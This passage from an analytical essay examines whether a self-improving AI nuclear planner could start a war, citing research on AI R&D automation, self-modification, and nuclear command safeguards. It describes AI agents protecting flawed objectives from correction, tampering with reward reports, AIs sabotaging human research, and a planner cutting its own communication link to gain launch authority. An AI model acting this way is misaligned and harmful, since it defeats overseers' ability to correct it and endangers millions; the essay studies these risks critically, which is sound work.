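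That last finding is directly relevant to the objection to Good, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, which is one skill an AI would need to design its successor. They gave models eight open-ended research problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. The model described an experiment, a coding agent ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the model read the results and planned the next one. Every model worked with the same coding agent, so the model's own programming ability made no difference. They also recruited 24 human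 experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration.

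This matters for diminishing returns because a model that reaches a known result sooner may still stop improving at about the same point. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that choosing better experiments could by itself sustain an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They present this as an illustration, which assumes that the trend continues and that their tasks resemble research at the leading laboratories. They designed the tasks to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback.

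Progress looks less impressive when answers are hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. In the original measurements, that length doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests measure skills that would help an AI to design its successor or a laboratory to automate its research, but not how much of either is happening.

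Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that AI progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The speedup may not extend to nuclear planning, because nobody can check a plan for nuclear war against real results.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a measure of what the company's research produces. He tracked pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model can compress text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures and writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight."

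Labs measure pretraining loss while developing a model, but it doesn't distinguish research by people from research by AI. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become much better at AI research without crossing a limit on loss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking more directly how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

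Limits on computing power have a similar gap. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that this weakens proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

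All this evidence is about successors and laboratories. None of it measures a deployed system that rewrites itself, as the planner does.

### Whether the objective survives

A self-improving planner is dangerous in the way the argument describes only if it keeps its objective. A rewrite that improved its planning but accidentally changed its objective might make it safer or more dangerous. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent would deliberately preserve its objective.

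In their model, an agent takes an action in the world at each step and also chooses which version of itself will act next. A utility function *u* gives every history of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1. What they call a realistic agent maximises

E[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …].

Here *u*₁ is the utility function the agent starts with, *h*ₜ is the history up to step *t*, and γ is again the discount rate. The agent takes into account that later versions of itself will choose later actions, but it judges the results by the utility function it has now.

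They proved that if the first version is optimal by this measure, every version it turns into will also choose optimal actions by *u*₁. If a new version would act worse by *u*₁ after some possible observation, the agent would expect more utility from staying as it is, so adopting that version could not be optimal. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

What the planner does on the tense day depends heavily on how it judges its future versions. Suppose it can keep its objective, adopt one with the penalty for foreign deaths, or adopt one that gives a score of 1 whatever happens. It would hold fire under either new objective.

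| New version | What it would do | Judged by the present objective | Judged by its own objective | Judged as if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present objective | Full strike | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Penalty for foreign deaths | Hold fire | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| Always scores 1 | Hold fire | 0.970 | 1 | 0.985 |

A realistic planner uses the third column and keeps its objective, while a planner that uses the fourth column switches to the objective that always scores 1. Everitt and colleagues call the second kind hedonistic. Their example is a system that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that changes its utility function, so it gives itself maximum utility forever and no longer has any reason to play well.

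In the last column, the planner judges by its current objective but overlooks that the new version will make the decisions. All three versions then look equally good to the planner, and it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues call this agent ignorant. They suggest that designers are likely to build one if they assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself.

A planner that loses its objective might still be dangerous. If it ends up with an objective that always scores 1, it has no reason to attack anyone and may not care whether people switch it off. But in the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, a hedonistic agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its false rewards, which could make it hard to stop and especially dangerous if it had access to missiles.

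A realistic agent protects a mistaken objective from correction as carefully as a good one. Everitt and colleagues add that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns what people want, a realistic agent has an incentive to turn itself into one that stops learning. In Russell's proposal for machines that remain uncertain about the true objective, the machine's aim therefore has to remain doing what is best for people, and learning should change only its beliefs about what that is.

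The theorem doesn't rule out every kind of cheating. It implies that the chess system won't rewrite its utility function, but the system might still alter the chessboard program to report a win. Likewise, if the planner's software counted reports of missile landings instead of the landings themselves, the planner might keep its objective unchanged and tamper with the reports. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, whereas a real system would have to predict this and might be wrong.

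In a laboratory, people decide how to train each new model, rather than the model choosing its own next version. This lets them correct an old objective, though they may also introduce a new mistake.

### Would an AI want a better successor?

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) applies the usual argument for AI risk to the AI itself. If a more capable system with different goals threatens the people who build it, it also threatens an AI that builds it. An AI that understood this would have reason not to improve itself until it could ensure that the new version shared its goals.

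In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful one to collect steel, and the steel collector starts taking apart the hardware its creator runs on. Giving both systems the same objective may not help. If each gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, they will compete for the same metal. Even if they share an objective, training might teach the older system to value bending metal and the newer one to value casting it, and each would then treat the other as a waste of resources.

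Salib expects AI systems to learn to recognise the danger of self-improvement before they can improve themselves, because a system that can do advanced machine learning research should also be able to see that a more capable system might have different goals. Ensuring that the more capable system has the same goals is probably harder still. He therefore predicts that once AI reaches roughly human level, progress will level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way."

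The planner is a useful test because its objective gives no weight to its own survival. Its formula does not depend on which system prevents the missiles from landing, so it would accept a replacement that prevented more of them. Salib allows for this in a footnote, saying that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a more powerful system that was perfectly aligned with its highest priorities. The argument therefore rests on the risk that the new version will pursue something else, not on the threat to the original's existence.

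Suppose that on the tense day the planner would score 0.985 as it is, 0.990 if improved with the same objective, and 0.960 if the change gave it a different objective. The change is worth making if the chance of ending up with a different objective is below about 17%. On a quiet day, holding fire already scores 0.9999, and a better planner could reach 0.99999 by finding a nearly perfect first strike. If ending up with a different objective would still score 0.960, the planner should accept the change only if the risk is below about 0.2%. Salib's argument therefore gives the planner more reason to avoid improving itself on a quiet day, when it has little to gain, than when a threat is near.

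The risk also depends on the kind of improvement. The planner's objective is an explicit formula that its search routine uses, so the planner could speed up the routine without changing the formula. Retraining a neural network is riskier, because its learned goals are spread over billions of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably. Salib describes faster hardware as a fairly low-risk improvement, and says his point about unreadable goals applies to current machine learning, not to every possible AI. He also thinks millions of exact copies might develop unwanted behaviour as a group, even though each copy had the original's goals.

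The 24-hour limit also removes any reason for the planner to start training a successor that takes a month, since that successor won't stop any missile today. The planner may still make an edit that helps within minutes.

In a laboratory, the AI's wishes matter much less, because people decide to build the next model. Salib recognises that competition may push them to continue, and suggests that AI systems might cooperate to prevent this, for instance by showing one another their code or sabotaging human research. Progress at Anthropic has accelerated since he wrote, but this is only weak evidence against his prediction, because the people directing the research want better models and nobody has tested what a human-level AI would choose if the decision were its own.

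### Testing a system that keeps changing

Militaries test weapons before relying on them. A test provides evidence about the version tested, but a self-improving system may soon be running a different one.

Suppose testers put the planner through 3,000 independent simulated crises and it never launches when it shouldn't. They can then be 95% confident that it would launch wrongly in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such crises. If the planner rewrites itself the next night, that result applies only to software that is no longer running. If the full test takes 30 days and the planner changes every night, the version they approve will always be 30 versions out of date.

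The testers could save time by running each new version on the old cases and looking for differences, which programmers call regression testing. This catches many accidents. But a planner that has only made its search faster may give the same answers in every old case and then, in a new situation, find a first strike that the slower version would have missed.

Another approach is to control how the system changes. Everitt and colleagues describe Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may rewrite its code only after proving that doing so will increase its expected utility. Such a proof would protect the planner from damaging itself, but it would not protect people abroad. It would show that the rewrite serves the planner's present objective, under which a more effective first strike might count as an improvement.

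The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, covers systems that change after they are fielded. Its 2023 version requires rigorous testing of hardware and software under realistic conditions before the military fields an autonomous weapon. If the weapon's operating state later changes, for example through machine learning, it has to go through testing and evaluation again to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. The directive doesn't forbid learning, but a planner that rewrote itself every night would need a new evaluation after each rewrite.

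This supports the most natural objection to premise 4, that no military would let launch software rewrite itself. Armed forces want nuclear systems to be predictable, and they can get most of the benefit of self-improvement without the danger by having the planner propose changes that engineers test on a separate copy before installing. Shanahan's remark that nobody had yet fielded a true self-learning system also supports the objection. A launch system that freely edits itself is probably the least realistic part of the scenario.

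The usual reply is that the software may still change quickly because AI at a contractor or laboratory writes the updates or designs the whole replacement. The military would test and freeze each release, so the version in service would be the one that passed. This solves the problem of nightly rewrites, but it doesn't ensure that anyone understands what they have approved. If AI lets a contractor write ten times as many changes while the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers must either give each change a tenth of the attention or leave most of them waiting.

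AI could also help with the reviewing, but METR's result on AI-designed evaluations suggests that, for now, models are much better at writing software than at designing tests for a capable system. Those evaluations tested AI models rather than weapons, so the comparison is loose. The result still fits a milder version of premise 4, in which capability grows faster than people can check it because they lack time and good tests, even if no system runs out of control.

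In this milder version, people can still refuse an update, which they couldn't do with a planner that edits itself. Refusing becomes harder if a rival installs a better planner every few months and the generals believe their old one would lose. Officials might then shorten the tests, or treat a new release as a minor revision of one they had already approved. Unless their approval covers only a particular version, any launch authority they have given to a planner they tested will pass to one they haven't tested.

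## How an AI system could come to hold authority over weapons

A tested planner can pass its launch authority to an untested one only if some government first granted that authority. Premise 5 is that the planner holds authority over weapons or can obtain it. A government could hand over the launch decision outright, or only for an emergency in which its leaders are dead or out of contact. It could keep the decision but let its officers get into the habit of approving whatever the planner recommends. It could give the planner control of conventional forces, which might be enough to start a nuclear war. The planner could also gain access that nobody meant to give it.

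### Handing over the launch decision

The main military argument for automating nuclear launch is lack of time. Andersen writes in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* that when bombers were the threat, radar stations in the Arctic would have given an American president an hour or more of warning. Missiles cut this to half an hour at most. Singer (2026) warns in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that boost-glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, leave less than ten minutes. In 2019 two American defence academics, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an AI that could order retaliation if the president had no time to do so. Shanahan, who was then running the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly favoured military AI, said that nuclear command and control "is the one area I pause".

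A government might also automate launch to make its threats more believable. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who gives the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because a computer doesn't take the harm of a nuclear war into account unless someone programs it to.

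This gives a government that wants to frighten its enemy a reason to want a fixed and narrow objective. The planner's indifference to foreign deaths, described earlier as a mistake that its programmers tried to fix, is useful to such a government. A machine whose objective could change would make a weaker threat.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in two surveys of the British public and one of members of Parliament. Everyone read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a vague Russian warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read that Vladimir Putin had explicitly threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version people would carry out the threat, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The first survey had 800 respondents and stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second, with about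 1,060 respondents, left that out because a real system might have an override. The third used the second survey's wording with 117 MPs, who each read both versions.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems more likely to carry it out | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Respondents are less willing to defy it | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
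| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

The MPs' answers matter most because a real threat would be aimed at people like them, but their answers are hard to interpret. They thought Russia was about as likely to use a nuclear weapon whether or not the threat was automated, but fewer of them would defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when they couldn't bargain with the other side's decision-maker. They conclude that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited, and they don't recommend automating.

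The surveys also made the threat unusually convincing by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. A real government would have to persuade its enemy that the system was switched on, and accept the risk of leaving it on. If the system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake each day, the risk over a month-long crisis would be about 3%.

### Orders for a government that has lost its leaders

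A leader who would never give up the launch decision while alive may still want to ensure that someone retaliates after an attack kills him. The Soviet Union built a system for this purpose called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. Accounts broadly agree that the high command would activate it in a crisis. If the system then lost contact with the leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions, command rockets would take off and radio the launch order to missiles across the country. Accounts disagree about whether a person had to make a decision between activation and the rockets' launch.

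Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a system that was almost entirely automatic. A small crew carried out some mechanical procedures, while the equipment detected explosions and loss of contact, put together an order with the unlock codes, and sent it to the command rockets. The missiles could then launch without their local crews. Blair based this on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. He also described a test on 13 November 1984, in which a radio station near Moscow sent an order to a command rocket, which relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, and the missile launched. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but it doesn't show whether sensors or officers would have started it in a war.

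According to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia’s Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, the last step was up to duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch the command rockets if they had advance permission, there was seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and all communications had failed.

Former Soviet officials interviewed by a Pentagon contractor also contradicted one another about whether the Soviets had deployed an automatic trigger. In a 1993 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the missile specialist Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed one with seismic, light and radiation sensors. Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it, and it "was never realized". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic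 Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that General Andrian Danilevich also said the Soviets had stopped developing such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials said that the Soviets had deployed the trigger but would activate it only in a crisis.

Andersen is therefore more definite than the evidence allows when he says that the machine launches all the remaining missiles once its sensors detect an attack. He also reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on combat duty, and that a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved. It is unclear from either remark what role people would play in the system today.

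Secrecy would have made Perimeter useless as the kind of threat Schwartz and Horowitz describe. Yarynich, a Soviet officer who visited its bunkers in the early 1980s, considered the secrecy utter stupidity because a retaliatory system deters only an enemy who knows about it, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

The United States gave similar emergency powers to military commanders. Blair wrote that they could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. A government that already lets a general make this decision in an emergency might find it easier to replace the general with a machine than to take the decision away from a living president.

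But replacing a simple trigger with an optimiser would create a new danger. Perimeter only checked whether certain conditions held, whereas an optimiser can sometimes score higher by bringing them about. Suppose the government gives the planner launch authority only after it has been out of contact with the leadership for ten minutes. On the tense day described earlier, striking first scores 0.015 more than holding fire. If cutting the link lowers the planner's score by less than that, it scores highest by cutting the link, waiting ten minutes and striking.

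The government could also require evidence that an enemy missile has landed on its territory. The planner would then gain nothing by cutting the link, because its score for the day would already be zero. It would have no reason to retaliate either, so it would be useless as a dead hand. To guarantee retaliation, the government would have to give it another objective, such as destroying as many enemy targets as possible after an attack, and that objective would also leave things out.

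### War games in which players automated launch

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how people react when they fear losing control of their nuclear weapons. They ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute over a border region. In the first round, a neighbouring nuclear power stirred up a revolt in the region, and in the second it invaded and considered a nuclear strike.

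Schneider and colleagues randomly divided the teams into four groups. Teams in the first group learned that the neighbour had a cyberweapon that would probably stop them from launching their own nuclear weapons. Teams in the second group had such a weapon to use against the neighbour. In the third group both sides had one, and in the fourth neither did.

The vulnerable teams didn't rush to launch before they lost the ability to. Nobody used nuclear weapons in the first round. Only 9% of teams did in the second, and all of them had the cyberweapon. Many players said their vulnerability had made them more cautious.

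However, many teams tried to get around the vulnerability by giving launch authority to junior commanders or to machines. One team planned to put its nuclear command system on "an autonomous level". Another planned to cut the neighbour's command links. It would also announce that all its own nuclear sites, including submarines, had automatic authority to retaliate if the neighbour used nuclear weapons or if "we lose the war", a condition that could turn a conventional defeat into a nuclear war.

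Schneider told Andersen that in many games, players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted to automate launch completely, and that this unsettled her most. She worried that leaders would use AI to reduce their uncertainty without understanding how uncertain the algorithms' outputs were.

The game is better evidence of what tempts people than of what governments would do. Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams chose automation. The full sample was much broader than the former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers Andersen describes. Of the players, 18% were students or in entry-level jobs, and only 16% said they had nuclear expertise. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyberweapon extreme, and considered such a weapon unlikely to work unless a country's command network was highly centralised and had few backups.

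The players also didn't have to say how they would build an automated launch system during a crisis. A real government probably couldn't build one in time. But if it already had a planner connected to its command network as an adviser, it might only have to change the planner's permissions. A system that officials installed for advice in peacetime could therefore make automation possible when they were most tempted by it.

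### Would leaders give up the decision?

Singer argues, mainly on political grounds, that no government is likely to give a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons, now or later. Leaders are usually confident in their own judgement, and they wouldn't let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. An elected leader who proposed this could expect a public outcry. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch.

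Singer also thinks that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They need AI to find moving targets in huge amounts of data, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. The American nuclear command system is three generations old and would cost billions of dollars to change. An AI would also have no nuclear wars to learn from, as Wiener recognized, and an enemy might fool it with false inputs. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence of China's general priorities, but a government might not publish a request for its most secret nuclear project.

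Most other evidence supports Singer's view of the present. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues in some areas, such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Joshua Keating, who interviewed people in the American nuclear establishment, told Lawfare that a former head of Strategic Command had assured him they weren't building the computer from the film *WarGames*.

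Singer's political argument is stronger against a leader giving up the decision while able to make it than against emergency delegation, because a leader loses no power by deciding what should happen after his death. The Soviet Union was authoritarian and still built Perimeter, whichever account of its trigger is correct. Singer's warning about boost-glide weapons also describes the pressure that led Lowther and McGiffin to propose automation.

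Competition could add to that pressure. Andersen expects any country that puts AI into its nuclear command to push others to follow, if only to keep their deterrents credible. Like Turchin and Denkenberger, Michael Klare, a professor of peace and security studies, fears a "flash war" between automated systems. In Andersen's illustration, an American AI misreads submarine movements as the start of an attack and prepares to strike. A Chinese AI detects the preparations and readies its own weapons, and the two keep responding to each other until they exchange nuclear strikes.

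But a country doesn't always need to copy its rival. If its submarines would survive a first strike, it can retaliate later, however fast the enemy's machines are. The pressure to copy is greater on a country that fears losing most of its weapons or its leaders at once. That may be why ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes an automated nuclear chain of command as something Russia needs and the United States doesn't.

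### Advice that people stop questioning

An AI planner doesn't need formal authority if people always do what it recommends. Singer thinks leaders wouldn't blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. But a leader's judgement depends on what advisers say, and an AI could influence that judgement long before anyone discusses a launch. Shanahan points out that the order to use a nuclear weapon comes at the end of a complex process involving many connected systems. Depending on the crisis, leaders may have anywhere from minutes to weeks to deliberate.

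The Soviet Union had some experience with this danger. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike but had no authority over any weapon. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their belief that the United States was aggressive. The biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

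A modern language model could be more persuasive because it can explain its conclusions. Andersen thinks such models may eventually write running accounts of a crisis for a president. Their choice of words could affect the president's decision even if nobody asked them to recommend a response. Singer also notes that leaders under time pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. An AI planner would probably produce its first plan before any human adviser had finished reading the reports.

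A good record could increase this influence without making the planner any safer. Suppose it advises the government every day for ten years without a crisis and always recommends holding fire. Officers would have good reason to trust it on quiet days, but they couldn't tell from its record whether it would recommend a first strike in a crisis. After ten years without a bad recommendation, they might also be less prepared to recognise one.

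### Control of conventional forces

Governments are much more willing to give AI a role in conventional war than in nuclear war. In 2023 the Pentagon clarified that it would allow the development of AI weapons that can fire without a person approving each shot. Andersen argues that an AI in charge of conventional forces could escalate a conflict until a panicked leader launched nuclear weapons. The AI could do this on purpose if a launch would help it achieve its assigned goal.

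The planner could cause such a war even without authority over nuclear weapons. If the government takes those weapons away but still lets it launch the cyberattack on the enemy's submarine links, the cyberattack still scores higher than holding fire, and the enemy still orders its submarines to launch in hour 30. Some of Schneider's players planned attacks that could be just as provocative. One team wanted to disable the neighbour's nuclear command with a cyberattack and then destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional ones.

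Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports that experts find it increasingly hard to separate decisions about nuclear targeting and escalation from conventional ones. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* warns that complex, entangled command networks can increase the risk of unintended escalation. A planner with authority over conventional missiles might therefore destroy a radar or command post that the enemy also needed for its nuclear forces.

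Singer writes that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran, and that AI helped to analyse potential targets and assign them for strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven supported the people choosing targets and had no authority over nuclear launch. Scharre and Depp likewise write that the Pentagon used AI in Iran to support intelligence analysis and planning.

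An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and the cause is still disputed. Newsweek describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the deaths to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

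The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If officers approved the strike because they trusted the system too much, Minab would be an example of how a system that only gives advice can gain authority in practice. If the main cause was an old database entry, the same mistake could have happened without AI.

### Access that nobody granted

An AI might also gain the technical ability to use a weapon without anyone giving it the authority. Keeping weapon systems disconnected from the internet reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Stuxnet, a cyberattack they attribute to the United States and Israel, which reached equipment at an Iranian nuclear facility even though the equipment was disconnected from the internet. People designed that attack for a particular plant, so it is only weak evidence that an AI could reach launch equipment by itself.

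Carelessness could have a similar effect. Officials might give the planner access to a network for an exercise and forget to revoke it, or connect two systems without noticing that one can send commands to the other. The planner could use such a connection without breaking any rule if its objective and instructions didn't mention it.

Military officers can have the ability to launch weapons without the authority to do so. Blair wrote in 1993 that the American and Russian militaries held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack, although many people believed that the presidents had to supply essential codes first. A general in that position may hold back out of loyalty, or from fear of punishment or the consequences of an attack. An AI planner with a fixed objective would hold back only if launching lowered its score.

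### What governments have promised

Singer notes that US law, in Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. But Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that works on nuclear risk, told Hirsh in 2025 that there was no standing Pentagon guidance, "as far as we can tell", on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command. A president could make every launch decision personally and still depend on AI for the warning, the list of options and estimates of their effects.

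In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping publicly agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step that leaves much work to do, but Singer says it was easy for the two leaders to rule out something they would never have considered. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as countries that have committed to limiting AI in nuclear command, but not Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

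Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but what they agreed is known mostly from spoken statements. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported for Reuters, under the same headline, that he counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

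Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. In its own account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent's version covers more than the 2024 agreement, because it applies to all military decisions that use AI. It may also require less, since a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, as an officer who approves a thousand targets a day might be. Even with the term "human control", people could still dispute whether emergency delegation counts, because a leader who switched on a system like Perimeter could say that a human had made the decision in advance.

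Governments have also discussed AI and nuclear weapons at the United Nations, and Andersen would like a global treaty that keeps AI out of nuclear command permanently. He admits that inspectors would find it hard to verify, because AI development doesn't require conspicuous missile silos or uranium plants, but he thinks it could help create a strong taboo. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) includes meaningful human control among five principles for using AI with nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements have to turn this broad political principle into operational safeguards to make such control real.

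## Access controls and human approval

Nuclear states have had operational safeguards for decades, mostly to stop accidents, theft and rogue crews. Premise 6 is that these safeguards would not stop the planner. Whether that is true depends largely on how the planner got its authority, because most safeguards check who is giving an order but very few check whether the order makes sense.

### Locks, keys and codes

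A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, after visitors from Congress had found a single American sentry guarding allied aircraft that carried American nuclear bombs.

The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or carrying out a critical step alone. In an American missile bunker, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and a launch normally also needs a second crew in another bunker. Each officer must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

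Authentication checks that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. The crew compares a code in the message with one they keep in a safe. If the two match, the order is valid and the crew is supposed to carry it out.

### The always/never dilemma

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the central problem of nuclear command the always/never dilemma. Most measures that make weapons more certain to work on a valid order also make unauthorised use harder to prevent, and most measures that prevent unauthorised use make weapons less certain to work. For example, a lock that stops a thief will also stop a legitimate crew if the code doesn't reach them.

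Military commanders have often cared more that weapons always work when ordered than that they are never used without authorization. Blair claimed in 2004 that the US Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at all zeros until 1977, so that no crew would have to wait for a code. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code. According to Shanahan, American nuclear command and control is officially required to be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring. Timeliness, survivability and endurance mainly concern getting an order through.

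To illustrate the dilemma with invented numbers, suppose an officer who has to approve launches would approve 10% of wrong orders and 98% of right ones. He would fail to approve the other 2% of right orders because he hesitated or was out of contact.

| Who has to approve | Chance that a wrong order goes through | Chance that a right order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 10% | 98% |
| Both of two officers | 1% | 96% |
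| Either of two officers | 19% | 99.96% |
| Any two of three officers | 2.8% | 99.9% |

Suppose each officer wrongly approves 10% of bad launch orders and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. Requiring two officers to approve makes a wrong launch ten times less likely than relying on one, but nearly doubles the chance that a correct order fails. Accepting either officer's approval does the reverse. Requiring approval from any two of three officers makes both errors less likely than relying on one, so reducing one risk doesn't have to increase the other. But these figures assume that the officers make their mistakes independently and that there is time to ask all three.

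### Genuine orders with a bad purpose

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. He could have used authentication to verify that an order came from the President, but not that the President had a good reason for it. The two-person rule wouldn't have helped either, because it applies to the people who carry out an order, and the President can give one without anyone's agreement.

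There is a good argument for having missile crews leave judgements about the purpose of a war to the President. If every crew judged for itself, the country couldn't rely on its weapons, and junior officers would be overruling an elected leader. The crews can defer to the President because he is supposed to have made that judgement.

If the government delegates launch authority to the planner, the crews rely on a formula for that judgement. On the tense day, the planner orders the full first strike, which will kill 20 million people. The order carries a valid code, so the crews authenticate it and turn their keys together, and the controls all work as designed without preventing the strike.

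The controls are much more useful if nobody has given the planner authority, because it then has no valid codes and the crews should reject its orders. It is hard to say how reliable this protection is. *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a passage in which Blair wrote that the United States and Russia both had very strict safeguards against unauthorised launch, but that the real level of protection "defies precise estimation" because the command systems and the threats to them are so complex. He added that serious deficiencies routinely came to light.

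Wiener's remark that fail-safe devices help only against dangers people already recognise applies to these controls too. A fail-safe device puts a machine into a harmless state when something goes wrong. A lift has brakes that grip the rails if the cable snaps, and engineers could design those brakes because they knew that cables snap.

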